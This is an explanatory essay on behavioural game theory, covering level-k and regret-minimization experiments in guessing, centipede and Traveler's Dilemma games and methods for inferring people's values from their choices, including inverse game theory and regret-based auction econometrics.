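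If both players have limits of 100 and 500 and your target is 0.5, your ideal guess lies between 50 and 250, but you can't guess below 100. A level-1 player still guesses 150, half of the average guess he expects from the other player. A regret minimizer guesses 175, midway between 100 and 250, because an ideal below 100 can cause no more regret than an ideal of exactly 100. Your lower limit changes how much you can regret, but not the average guess you expect from the other player.

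The 88 people in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's main treatments played 16 such games without feedback. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 different whole-number guesses, so repeatedly matching a theory's exact prediction is very unlikely to be luck. Forty-three people made exactly the guess that one type predicts in at least 7 of the 16 games. Of these, 20 fit level 1, 12 fit level 2, 3 fit level 3 and 8 fit equilibrium.

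Costa-Gomes and Crawford also tested for types they had left out by treating each person's 16 guesses as a possible type and checking whether it explained other people's guesses better than the types they had included. They found no sign of a sizable missing group. This alone wouldn't exclude regret minimizers, who might be mistaken for level 1 players in games where the two rules agree, but García-Pola's analysis addressed that possibility directly.

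### Whether the result covers the iterated procedure

García-Pola tested minimax regret, which is only the first round of Halpern and Pass's iterated procedure, but the result also applies to the full procedure. Any strategy that survives all the rounds must survive the first, so someone who follows the full procedure also minimizes regret in the ordinary sense. If nobody consistently chooses strategies that survive the first round, nobody consistently follows the full procedure.

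A defender could answer this argument by changing the procedure. A player who starts from a smaller set of strategies, or who randomizes, may choose something that the first round would have deleted from the full set. Both replies are logically sound, but the smaller set would need independent support, and the version with randomization has already failed to predict Player 2's choices in asymmetric matching pennies.

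A more modest defense is that people minimize regret only in some games. García-Pola found that nobody does so systematically, which doesn't rule out occasional use. It would help to know in advance in which games people minimize regret, but Halpern and Pass offer only the broad condition that players are intelligent and inexperienced, which fits most laboratory subjects on their first attempt. Franke and Galeazzi's evolutionary simulations don't help much either, because they show that minimizing regret can be advantageous when thinking takes effort, not that people do it.

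### Sixteen centipede games

The guessing games support level-k, but people might reason differently when they take turns. Iriberri and colleagues recruited 151 people at the University of the Basque Country to play 16 centipede games of six moves each. For each game, everyone chose in advance whether to stop at their first, second or third turn or always pass, so the data show what a person would have done even when their opponent would have stopped the game first. Nobody learned anything about others' choices until the end.

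Iriberri and colleagues designed the games so that the theories would predict different choices. The total money grew in eight games, stayed constant in two, shrank in two, and rose and fell in four. They needed this variety because the two standard versions do little to distinguish the theories. In McKelvey and Palfrey's game, where the piles double, most of the theories predict that players will stop late, and in the standard constant-sum game most predict that they will stop early.

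They then estimated a mixture-of-types model, which assumes that each person belongs to one type in all 16 games. The estimated shares of types are those that make the observed choices most probable. A person with error rate *ε* follows their type's rule with probability 1 − *ε* and otherwise picks one of the four plans at random.

```
chance of the predicted plan:    (1 - ε) + ε/4
chance of each other plan:       ε/4
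```

A second version assumes that people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff. QRE already includes errors, so it needs no separate mistake rate. The table gives the shares after Iriberri and colleagues dropped types with negligible support.

| Type | Equal mistakes | Costly mistakes rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 8% | 11% |
| Level 1 | 31% | 43% |
| Level 2 | 21% | 8% |
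| Level 3 | 11% | 6% |
| QRE | 27% | 29% |
| Optimist, who aims for the highest possible payoff | 3% | 3% |

Level-k accounts for about 60% of people and QRE for nearly 30%, and the estimates generally assign each person clearly to one type. The two theories therefore describe different people. Earlier researchers had treated them as competing explanations of everyone's choices, partly because they predict similar behavior in many games.

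Simple models of altruism and dislike of inequality barely improved the explanation of people's choices. When Iriberri and colleagues let the strength of these preferences vary, 14% of people were classified as one of these types, but their estimated preferences were so weak that they mostly behaved like selfish equilibrium players. The altruistic type matched equilibrium in 26 of 32 decisions, and the inequality-averse type matched it in 30.

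They also tested an older explanation, in which rational players suspect that some opponents are altruists. About 11% of people fit this explanation, and nearly all of them would otherwise have counted as level-k. But it fits the data only if those players believed that 68% of others were altruists, when hardly any were, according to the estimates.

The level-k shares look less impressive given the mistake rates. In the version where a mistake is equally likely to land on any plan, the rate for level 1 is 0.60, so a level-1 player picks the predicted plan only about 55% of the time, and a level-2 player about 50%. Random choice would give 25%, so these types describe a real tendency, but they leave a large part of each person's behavior unexplained.

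A model with this many types might also fit existing data well but predict new games badly. Iriberri and colleagues checked this by predicting each of 16 games with a model estimated on the other 15. In predicting individuals' choices, the mixture improved on random guessing by almost 90%, which means it was right nearly half the time. Level-k alone improved on random guessing by less than 80%. In predicting the whole group's behavior, the mixture beat random guessing in every game, whereas level-k, QRE and equilibrium each did worse than random in at least two.

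None of the candidate types was a regret minimizer. In the doubling game, regret minimization again coincides with level 1. Under both, Player 1 always passes and Player 2 stops at the last move. Only 22% of participants in Player 1's role chose always to pass, and 51% in Player 2's role planned to stop at the last move.

Iriberri and colleagues looked for missing types by using each participant's own choices as an extra candidate. Eight people's choices met their criteria for a possible new type, but all eight sets of choices turned out to be blends of neighboring levels. This check should have found any large group whose choices differed from every listed type's in at least half the games, but it could have missed regret minimizers whose choices differed from level 1's in fewer than half. García-Pola's specially designed games are therefore the better evidence against regret minimization.

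### Limits of the rival models

If a level measures how deeply someone reasons, it should carry over from one game to another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, found no correlation between people's estimated levels in guessing games and their levels in games where players try to undercut each other. According to Iriberri and colleagues, the levels were stable within each kind of game. They found similar stability among centipede games. When they estimated people's types 16 times, leaving out one game each time, 77% of people kept the same type in at least 12 of the estimations.

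*Naivete and Sophistication in Initial and Repeated Play in Games* (García-Pola and Iriberri, 2019) also reports no correlation between how sophisticated people were the first time they played and when they played repeatedly. A level therefore seems to describe how a person approaches a particular kind of game, not a stable trait. Knowing that someone is at level 2 in a guessing game gives little reason to expect level 2 from them in the Traveler's Dilemma.

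Many people don't fit any type well. After Costa-Gomes and Crawford added data on which payoff information people looked up, they could reliably classify 55 of their 88 participants. *Who is Strategic?* reports that a conventional method classified only 30% of participants in 20 similar guessing games. Someone who fits no type may be confused, follow a rule that isn't among the types, or have beliefs that the model doesn't allow.

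The level-k model excludes some ordinary beliefs. A level-k player always expects the opponent to reason one step less than he does, and even in the cognitive hierarchy model, no player thinks an opponent might reason further than he does. But a beginner facing a chess master probably does think that. He can't predict the master's moves, because he would have to reason as far as the master does. He might play safe, guess, or trust the master to find an outcome that suits them both. Minimax regret still gives him a way to choose, since it doesn't require a prediction.

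Level-k also leaves out how people feel about others' outcomes. In the 78 two-by-two games, participants who otherwise followed level-k tended to depart from it when both level 1 and Nash equilibrium led to unfair and inefficient outcomes. They turned instead to what Camilo Moore and colleagues call a near-equal split, the outcome with the smallest difference in payoffs among those where neither player can gain without the other losing. This happened most in games resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma and in games where coordination is risky or favors one player.

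That finding seems to conflict with the small role of altruism in the centipede experiment. But the types in that experiment had to prefer altruism or equality in all 16 games, so a person who turns to fairness only when self-interest gives a poor joint result would not fit them. The games also differ. Iriberri and colleagues note that an experiment by Paul Healy did find support for social preferences in centipede games, although in all of his games the total payoff grew as play continued, which makes generosity more attractive.

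### Prediction by machine learning

Theorists can also compare a model with a machine-learning algorithm, which looks for patterns in people's choices without a theory of why they make them. If the algorithm predicts much better than the theory, the theory is missing a pattern in those choices. Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang made this comparison in 2019 for games with three actions per player. Camilo Moore and colleagues recount that a risk-averse form of level 1 best explained the most common choice in games with randomly generated payoffs.

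Fudenberg and Liang then generated games in which they expected level 1 to predict choices badly. In these games, people more often chose actions that led to a Nash equilibrium that was best for both players. Camilo Moore and Nagel reported in 2026 that, in the same games, the near-equal split predicted the most common choices significantly better than this efficient equilibrium did. It did about as well as the benchmark, bagged decision trees, which average the predictions of many branching sequences of yes-or-no questions about a game.

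A one-sentence rule thus did about as well as a flexible algorithm, which suggests that there was little further regularity to find. But the games came from a search for cases where level 1 fails, so they don't show how often people use the rule in other games. Predicting the most common choice is also easier than predicting what each person does. An algorithm could score well by learning that 60% of people choose A, without learning who they are or whether they chose A out of fairness, caution or habit.

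### Regret as a feeling

People may still feel regret in games even though minimax regret fails as a general rule. Vravosinos quotes the economist Robert Sugden, who argued in 1985 that the intensity of regret may depend on how much a person blames himself for the original decision, as well as on the difference between two payoffs.

Blame is harder to assign in a game than in the fruit seller's problem, because another person helped to cause the result. Suppose the reward is 2, and one traveler claims 97 while the other claims 2. The first traveler gets nothing, and by the formula his regret is 2 dollars. He may feel angry with the other traveler, who also gave up most of the money, and hardly blame himself. If he claims 98 and the other claims 97, the formula gives a regret of 3 dollars, and he may well think that he should have expected it. Someone who wanted to avoid self-reproach might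 therefore give less weight to an opponent's foolish choices than to predictable ones, whereas minimax regret treats all the opponent's choices alike.

Regret could also depend on what people expect to find out. García-Pola told UNSW Business School that regret might weigh more on managers because everyone can see both their decisions and the outcomes they missed. Participants in the guessing and centipede experiments got no feedback while they were choosing, which may have made regret less vivid. Someone who thinks the emotion of regret drives these choices could fairly ask for tests in which players know they will see what they missed. Those tests would be less informative about Halpern and Pass's theory, in which players minimize regret whether or not they learn what the opponent did.

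## How does the assumed model of choice change the values inferred from a game?

The models discussed so far predict choices from payoffs. Inferring what someone values is the inverse problem. An observer sees the person's choices, assumes a model that links values to choices, and looks for a reward function (a numerical description of what the person values) that would have produced those choices under that model. Bayes' rule gives this problem a standard form.

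```
P(R | choice, M)  is proportional to  P(choice | R, M) × P(R)
```

*R* is a reward function, *M* is the assumed model of choice, and *P*(*R*) is how likely the observer thought *R* was before seeing the choice. The other term on the right, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with reward function *R* would make this choice. The observer can't calculate it without *M*, so two observers who see the same choice and start with the same *P*(*R*) can reach different conclusions about the person's values if they assume different models of choice.

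### One claim and three models

In a hypothetical example, a traveler claims 97 in the Traveler's Dilemma with a penalty of 2. Each traveler values his own payoff plus *w* times the other's payoff, and both have the same *w*. The weight *w* is 0 for a selfish traveler and 1 for one who values the other's dollar as much as his own.

An observer who assumes equilibrium and sees both travelers claim 97 infers that neither would gain by changing his claim. Staying at 97 is worth 97 + 97*w* to a traveler. Claiming 96 would give him 98 and the other 94, worth 98 + 94*w*, so staying is at least as good if *w* is 1/3 or more. Claiming less than 96 would leave both travelers worse off than claiming 96. Claiming more than 97 would give him 95 and the other 99, worth 95 + 99*w*, so staying is at least as good if *w* is 1 or less. The observer concludes that *w* is between 1/3 and 1. For a general penalty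 *p*, the lower limit is (*p* − 1)/(*p* + 1).

These limits would be the same if both travelers had claimed 60. For any *w* from 1/3 to 1, every common claim from 2 to 100 is an equilibrium, so observing a claim of 97 doesn't narrow that range for *w*.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, a selfish player could claim 97 under either iterated regret minimization or level-1 reasoning, so an observer who assumes either model can explain that claim without assuming altruism.

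A little altruism changes the regret prediction. If *w* is 0.2 and the other traveler claims *m*, the best reply is still *m* − 1, now worth 1.2*m* + 0.4. Claiming more than *m* is worth 1.2*m* − 1.6, so the regret from claiming too much is 2. The regret from claiming too little is largest when the other traveler claims 100, where it equals 1.2 × (99 − *s*) for a claim of *s*. That is 2.4 for a claim of 97 and 1.2 for 98. Claims of 98, 99 and 100 remain after the first round because their largest regret is only 2. In the second round their largest regrets are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so this traveler claims 98.

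Repeating the calculation for other values of *w* gives the table below. At the boundaries between ranges, a model may allow more than one claim.

| Observed claim | *w* if both make this claim in equilibrium | *w* under iterated regret minimization | *w* under level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 1/3 to 1 | above −1/9, up to 0 | 0 to 1/7 |
| 98 | 1/3 to 1 | above 0, up to 1/3 | 1/7 to 1/3 |
| 99 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 0.6 | 1/3 to 0.6 |
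| 100 | 1/3 or more | 0.6 or more | 0.6 or more |

The two non-equilibrium models give similar answers, and under both of them a higher claim indicates more concern for the other traveler. An observer who assumes equilibrium can infer almost nothing about that concern from the size of the claim. The inferences differ most for a claim of 97. The observer who assumes equilibrium infers that the person is fairly generous, while the other two infer that the person is selfish or nearly so.

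A second observation can make the inference worse. Suppose the same two travelers play again with a penalty of 20 and both claim 61, as selfish regret minimizers would. The equilibrium observer now infers that *w* is at least 19/21, or about 0.90. His range has narrowed from 1/3–1 to 0.90–1, which is further from the true value of 0. He wouldn't notice a problem, because any pair of equal claims is an equilibrium for travelers with a *w* in that range.

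### When the observer is unsure of the model

An observer can also assign probabilities to the models. Suppose *w* is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the travelers are equally likely to be playing an equilibrium or minimizing regret. Three types of traveler could then claim 97. A selfish regret minimizer, with a *w* of 0, would claim it for certain, while equilibrium players with a *w* of 0.5 or 0.8 could be at any of 99 common claims. If each of those claims is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the selfish regret minimizer a probability of 99/101, or about 98%.

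That figure depends on what the observer thinks altruistic players do when there are many equilibria. If they always settle on a common claim from 95 to 100, each with probability 1/6, the figure falls to 75%. It also depends on initially giving regret minimization an even chance, which García-Pola's experiment makes hard to defend. An observer who replaced regret minimization with level 1 would still conclude that the traveler is probably selfish, because 0 is the only one of the four values of *w* that allows a level-1 player to claim 97.

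### Why better prediction does not settle the values

Experiments can therefore help an observer choose among models, but even a model that predicted every choice perfectly would not determine the person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, the decision procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. They assume that the observer already knows the policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so further observation could add no information.

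They then prove that any reward function fits any policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy regardless. They also describe three pairs that fit every policy. Applied to someone who claims 97, these are:

- a person who values nothing, with a planner that always claims 97
- a person who values the act of claiming 97 for its own sake and is perfectly rational
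- a person who dislikes the act of claiming 97 and is perfectly irrational, always choosing what he likes least.

More generally, reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behavior unchanged. A traveler who wants money and pursues it sensibly acts the same as one who hates money and is as bad as possible at avoiding it, so no experiment on their choices could tell them apart.

When an observer does not know how rational a person is, seeing the person in more situations may not help the observer infer their values. This differs from two problems that researchers already knew about. One is that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, leaves the best choice unchanged, but it doesn't change which outcomes the person prefers. The other is that an observer may have seen a perfectly rational person in too few situations, where seeing more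 situations helps.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood of a policy *π* given a reward function is an average over planners *d*.

```
P(π | R) = sum of P(π | R, d) × P(d) over all planners d
```

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this has no value until the observer supplies *P*(*d*), which cannot be inferred from the observed policy. They compare this problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

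Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann test whether that would help here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the three odd pairs contain hardly anything else, so they are close to the simplest possible. Reversing a sensible pair adds only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't rule out the money-hater either.

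They argue that a sensible description of a person is more complex than the odd ones because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it appears. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of those people's values would have to get such details right. This argument is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that judgments of rationality differ between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time. The results about the odd and reversed pairs are firmer, although they too assume a reasonable choice of programming language. Even without the conjecture, those results leave an observer no way to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

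Someone who only wants to predict behavior can ignore this problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes two theories that make identical predictions, so no data can change their relative probability, and either one works for prediction. But an observer who wants to give the traveler something he values has to know whether he wants money or hates it.

### What normative assumptions can add

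People often agree when they judge one another's values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behavior. They call these normative assumptions, and they see their result as a reason to look for good ones.

Equilibrium, level-k and regret minimization all assume that people are trying, in some fashion, to get more of what they want. None of them allows for a traveler who systematically pursues the opposite. This assumption is sensible but does not come from the 97, and it is why the table above contains ranges of *w* instead of every possible number.

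Another option is to look at how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a full house and Bob can beat her only with four tens. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and call because four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests he has them. The call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. But the observer would have to know what the parts of the program meant, which is much harder with a brain.

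Costa-Gomes and Crawford recorded which payoffs their participants looked up before guessing. If a traveler never looked up what the other traveler would receive, most people would take that as evidence that he gave it no weight. This inference assumes that people look at what they care about, but it would help distinguish a selfish level-1 player from an altruist playing in equilibrium.

### Expressed regret as evidence

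Armstrong proposes regret as a different source of evidence in *Normative assumptions*. People often say they regret something when it turns out differently from what they wanted, and an observer could assume that such feelings and statements carry true information about the reward function. Regret here means the everyday reaction to an outcome, not the quantity in minimax regret.

In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. The person says "I'm happy with my gift" after getting the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" after getting the iPhone. Without an assumption about regret, an observer knows only that the person chose to make these sounds, perhaps because they enjoy saying the first sentence after receiving swords. If the observer assumes that expressed regret is truthful, they can infer that the person values the sword more than the iPhone.

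Even then, he might be completely irrational. He could want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail so badly at lying that he tells the truth. Armstrong addresses this by letting the person influence which gift arrives. If he repeatedly tries to get the sword and then says he is glad to have it, it is simpler to suppose that he is rational than that he is irrational in what he says but not in what he does. Simplicity could not solve the problem alone, but it helps once the observer has added the assumption about regret.

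The idea would work well in the Traveler's Dilemma. Suppose a traveler claims 97 and then learns that the other traveler claimed 100. If his *w* is below 1/3, his best claim would have been 99, which would have paid him 101 and the other traveler 97. If his *w* is above 1/3, his best claim would have been 100, which would have paid them 100 each. So an experimenter could ask which claim he now wishes he had made. An answer of 99 would suggest that he is mostly selfish, and an answer of 100 that he cares about the other traveler's money, whatever reasoning led him to claim 97.

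Statements of regret are not always sincere, however. Armstrong notes that a person may be speaking privately or may be thanking a beloved but formal relative for the gift. A traveler might likewise say "100" to seem generous. The observer then needs a theory of when to believe people, and a complicated theory makes it difficult again to separate values from biases and noise. Armstrong suggests asking people whether the regret they or others expressed in a given situation was likely to be genuine, but this would require also assuming that their answers are right. A commenter on the post adds that someone who regrets every choice would reveal nothing. Armstrong calls the assumption about regret only "kinda" correct and says it needs other assumptions to balance it, since a helper that relied on it alone might simply minimize expressed regret.

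### Inverse game theory

Economists and computer scientists usually take a narrower approach, called inverse game theory. They assume a decision procedure, most often some kind of equilibrium, and ask which payoffs are consistent with the observed play.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, assume that the observer knows the players' equilibrium behavior exactly. They use correlated equilibrium, in which an outside mediator may privately recommend an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. If *q*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a player chooses *a* while the others choose *b*, then for every alternative *a'* the player's payoffs *u* must satisfy

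```
sum over b of  q(a, b) × [u(a, b) - u(a', b)]  ≥  0
```

When the observer knows *q*, each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the unknown payoffs, so linear programming can find payoffs that satisfy them all. The conditions *w* ≥ 1/3 and *w* ≤ 1 in the luggage example are two such inequalities. Each additional game the observer sees adds more inequalities, which can shrink the set of possible payoffs but never enlarge it.

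The payoffs can be too numerous to list. With *n* players and *t* actions each, a player has *t*^*n* possible outcomes to value. Kuleshov and Schrijvers therefore study games with more structure, such as traffic games in which a driver's travel time depends on how many others use the same roads. They show that an observer can infer the payoffs of most such games in a manageable amount of time, even though finding a Nash equilibrium from known payoffs is hard. If the observer doesn't know the structure, for instance who affects whom, the general problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

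Even when the calculation is fast, many different payoffs can fit the same behavior. Payoffs of zero for every outcome always satisfy the inequalities, since a player who cares about nothing never gains by switching. Multiplying every payoff in a solution by the same positive number also gives a solution. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude the zero solution by requiring each player's payoff parameters to add up to 1. They can then describe the whole set of remaining solutions, and if that set is large, the observer has reason not to be confident in any one of them. Their results are mathematical proofs and involve no human data.

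Some methods pick one answer from the set. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* selects a point well inside the set, called the incenter, because the parameters there can be the most robust to the observed behavior. In the luggage example, this would be a value well inside the range from 1/3 to 1. That choice may be prudent, but a claim of 97 doesn't make the middle of the range more likely than the ends.

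Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, allow the players to be out of exact equilibrium. They measure a player's regret as the average amount the player could have gained by following some rule for switching actions. Unlike minimax regret, this is an average over actual play. Their prediction must leave the players with no more regret than the observed behavior did, whatever the players' true payoffs are.

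The 2011 version of *Computational Rationalization* avoids the difficulty of solving for two unknowns multiplied together, the payoffs and the predicted behavior, by giving an equivalent set of conditions in terms of the observed behavior alone. The observed behavior always satisfies these conditions, but infinitely many other patterns of behavior usually do too. According to Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, the method chooses among these patterns by maximum entropy, which favors the most random one, and its main goal is to predict behavior. It can therefore make its predictions without determining what the players value.

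### What quantal response equilibrium adds

An equilibrium player who always chooses *a* over *b* reveals that *a* is at least as good, but not by how much. Quantal response equilibrium, in which worse choices are rarer but still occur, makes the frequency of mistakes informative. Dividing the logit formula for one action by the formula for another and taking logarithms gives

```
ln[ P(a) / P(b) ]  =  λ × (expected payoff of a - expected payoff of b)
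```

Suppose a player chooses *a* 80% of the time and *b* 20% of the time. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is ln 4, or about 1.39. If *λ*, which measures sensitivity to payoffs, is 0.1 per dollar, then dividing by *λ* shows that *a* is worth about $13.90 more than *b*. This equation gives the size of the difference in value, whereas an inequality would only bound it.

Liao and colleagues use these equations for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the players have *m* and *n* actions, there are *m* + *n* − 2 equations. A game with ten actions each has 18 equations and 100 unknown payoffs, so the observer needs further assumptions. Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a sum of known features of the outcome, multiplied by *d* unknown weights. The observed play determines the weights uniquely if *d* of the equations are independent,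 so at most 18 weights can be identified in this game. Otherwise, their method returns a set of possible weights. With more data, this estimated set approaches the true set of possible weights, but it doesn't shrink to a single point.

The zero-sum assumption also fixes in advance how the two players' payoffs are related, so an observer using the method could not discover that one player was being kind to the other.

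The calculation also treats *λ* as known. In the example with 80% and 20%, a *λ* of 0.05 would imply a payoff difference of about $27.70 instead of $13.90 from the same behavior. Because the equation contains only the product of *λ* and the payoff difference, we can't use it to distinguish a careful person with little at stake from a careless person with a lot at stake.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) try to estimate both the reward weights and *λ* in the same kind of game. Instead of *λ* they use its inverse, the temperature, which is higher for more random players. They resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the vector of reward weights has length 1. The weights and the temperature are then uniquely determined if the equations contain enough independent information and the players do not choose completely at random.

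They tested the method on simulated games with ten actions per player, five weights, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 observations.

| Method | Assumed temperature | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind method | estimated | 0.12 |
| Standard method | 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Standard method | 1 | 0.50 |
| Standard method | 4 | 1.04 |

The errors in the last two rows are almost entirely errors of scale. For a weight vector of length 1, halving the temperature halves the estimated weights, an error of 0.5, and doubling it doubles them, an error of 1. The blind method avoids these errors because the length it assumes was correct in the simulation, but nobody knows the right length for real people. When Virk and colleagues deliberately gave the method the wrong length, its temperature estimate was off by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights stayed accurate.

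Relative sizes are enough for some questions, including how much a traveler cares about the other's payoff. If a whole group plays the Traveler's Dilemma according to QRE, with the same *λ* and *w*, then for each pair of neighboring claims

```
ln[ P(s+1) / P(s) ]  =  λ × (change in own expected payoff)
                        + λw × (change in other's expected payoff)
```

An observer who knows how often people make each claim can calculate both changes. Two such equations are generally enough to find *λ* and *λw*, and dividing the second by the first gives *w*. The result doesn't depend on how much a dollar means to these people, because that affects both terms equally. QRE can therefore identify *w* where Nash equilibrium allows a wide range of values.

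The inferred values are still only as accurate as the assumed model. Most of Goeree and Holt's students claimed the maximum of 300 cents when the penalty was 5 cents. Raising a claim from 299 to 300 costs a student 4 cents and gives the other student 6 if the other claims 300, and it costs 5 cents and gives 5 if the other claims 299. Under QRE, people can choose 300 more often than 299 only if *w* is above 2/3. An observer who trusted the model would conclude that these students valued a stranger's cent at more than two thirds of their own. But 300 also survives the first round of minimax regret when *w* is 0, and a student could have picked the top of the range without much thought.

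## Do regret-based methods recover people's values more accurately than equilibrium-based ones?

Researchers can check an inference about people's values when they have assigned those values themselves. A few experiments of this kind compare methods that assume equilibrium with methods that assume people keep their regret low. But the regret in these studies is external regret, which differs from the regret in iterated regret minimization.

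### External regret and minimax regret

External regret belongs to repeated play. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it per round as follows.

```
external regret = [ (total payoff of the best single action, repeated every round)
                    - (total payoff actually obtained) ] / (number of rounds)
```

A player can calculate minimax regret before a game begins by considering everything the opponents might do, but nobody can calculate external regret until afterwards, because it depends on what the opponents actually did.

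External regret over repeated play can differ greatly from regret in a single game, as in the Traveler's Dilemma with a penalty of 2. If two selfish travelers follow iterated regret minimization, both claim 97 in every round. Each receives 97 per round but could have received 98 by always claiming 96, so each has an external regret of 1 per round, however long they play. Two travelers who always claim 2 have no external regret, because no other claim pays more against 2. Yet in a single game, 2 is the claim with the largest possible regret, 97.

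An observer who looked for the values that minimize external regret would also misjudge the travelers who claim 97. Their external regret is 1 if they are selfish, but zero if each gives the other's payoff a weight between 1/3 and 1. The observer would therefore conclude that they are fairly generous, as would an observer who assumes equilibrium. So if a method based on external regret recovers people's values well, that suggests people learn to do about as well as the best fixed action. It is not evidence that they follow iterated regret minimization, because in this game the method would fail on anyone who did.

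Keeping external regret low takes little knowledge or foresight. A learning rule has vanishing regret if its external regret per round approaches zero over time, whatever the other players do. One such rule, exponential weights, chooses actions at random, with higher probability for those that would have given a higher total payoff so far. Hartline shows that with *k* actions, *n* rounds and payoffs from 0 to *h*, its expected regret per round is at most 2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*) at a suitable learning rate. With 60 actions and 1,500 rounds, this bound is about a tenth of the largest possible payoff. The player has to find out after each round what payoff every action would have given, but doesn't need a theory about the opponents.

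### Choosing the value with the least regret

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used external regret to infer how much advertisers value a click. Search engines auction ad positions beside search results, and an advertiser usually pays only when someone clicks. The search engine sees the bids but not what a click is worth to each advertiser. Earlier methods assumed that the bids were in equilibrium and worked backward to the values. Nekipelov and his colleagues assumed only that each advertiser had low external regret, meaning that he did nearly as well as he would have done with the best single bid in hindsight. This is the same as assuming a Nash equilibrium if nobody's bid ever changes, but it is a weaker assumption if bids do change, because advertisers can satisfy it without correct beliefs about each other.

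*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) presents a simple version of the method, which tries a list of candidate values for each bidder.

```
for each candidate value v:
    actual(v) = total profit from the bids he made, if his value were v
    best(v)   = highest total profit from any single fixed bid, if his value were v
    regret(v) = best(v) - actual(v)
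estimate = the v with the smallest regret(v)
```

The calculation leaves the other players' bids unchanged. As a toy example, suppose that in each of four rounds the highest bidder wins an item and pays his own bid, and that he still wins if he ties with a rival.

| Round | Highest rival bid | Bidder's own bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | wins, pays 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | wins, pays 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | wins, pays 5 |
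| 4 | 7 | 4 | loses |

He wins three items and pays 13 in total, so his profit is 3*v* − 13. A fixed bid of 3 would have won two items for 6, a fixed bid of 4 would have won three for 12, and a fixed bid of 7 would have won all four for 28. The observer considers values of 5, 10 and 20.

| Candidate value | Actual profit | Best fixed bid | Profit from that bid | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
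| 10 | 17 | 4 | 18 | 1 |
| 20 | 47 | 7 | 52 | 5 |

The estimate is 10. If the item were worth only 5 to him, he would have bid too much, and if it were worth 20, he should have bid enough to win the fourth item too.

With more candidate values, though, the answer is less definite, because every value from 6 to 16 gives the same regret of 1, the smallest possible. The lower limit comes from the fixed bid of 3, which would have won one fewer item and saved 7. The upper limit comes from the fixed bid of 7, which would have won one more item and cost an extra 15. Nekipelov and his colleagues write these comparisons as a condition that must hold for every alternative bid.

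```
v × (extra clicks from the alternative bid)  ≤  (extra cost of that bid) + ε
```

Here *ε* is the regret the observer allows. Clicks, costs and regret are all averages over the rounds. The pairs of *v* and *ε* that satisfy all the conditions form what they call the rationalizable set. Allowing more regret widens the range of possible values. In the toy auction, a total regret of 2 would allow any value from 5 to 17. To get a single estimate, they choose the value with the smallest regret relative to the profit from the best fixed bid.

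Nekipelov and his colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine Microsoft Bing advertising accounts that changed their bids often. In a typical account, bids averaged around 60% of the estimated value. For almost 30% of the advertisements in an account, the bids were consistent with some value and almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly up to about 40%, which the researchers read as a sign that the advertisers were still learning. But nobody outside the companies knew what a click was worth to them, so the researchers could not use the data to check whether the estimates were right.

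### An auction experiment with known values

Nisan and Noti could check the method because they had assigned the values themselves in an earlier auction experiment with Ilan Yaniv. The experiment had 120 participants in 24 groups of five. Each group competed for five advertising positions in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and participants could change their bids at any time. The chance of a click was 38% in the best position and 2% in the worst. Within each group, the experimenters randomly assigned the five participants values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click.

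Half the groups used the generalized second-price auction (GSP), in which each bidder pays roughly the next-highest bid. The other half used the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction (VCG), in which each bidder pays for the loss his presence causes the other bidders. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy under VCG but not under GSP. Within each half, some groups knew their values and others had to work them out from their earnings.

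The bids did not settle into an equilibrium under either rule. Participants changed them increasingly often, even when they knew their values and the VCG rule made truthful bidding the best strategy. Their regret fell as they gained experience, which fits the assumption behind the regret method, but it varied widely between participants in the second half of the session. Those with a value of 45 lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with a value of 21 lost more than 50%.

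This percentage makes the low-value bidders' losses look larger than they were in coins, since even their best fixed bid earned little. But they systematically bid too much. Nisan and Noti suggest that these players kept trying to win because they were frustrated that sensible bidding left them in the worst positions. The values were assigned at random, so the difference can't come from the education or character of the people who received low ones.

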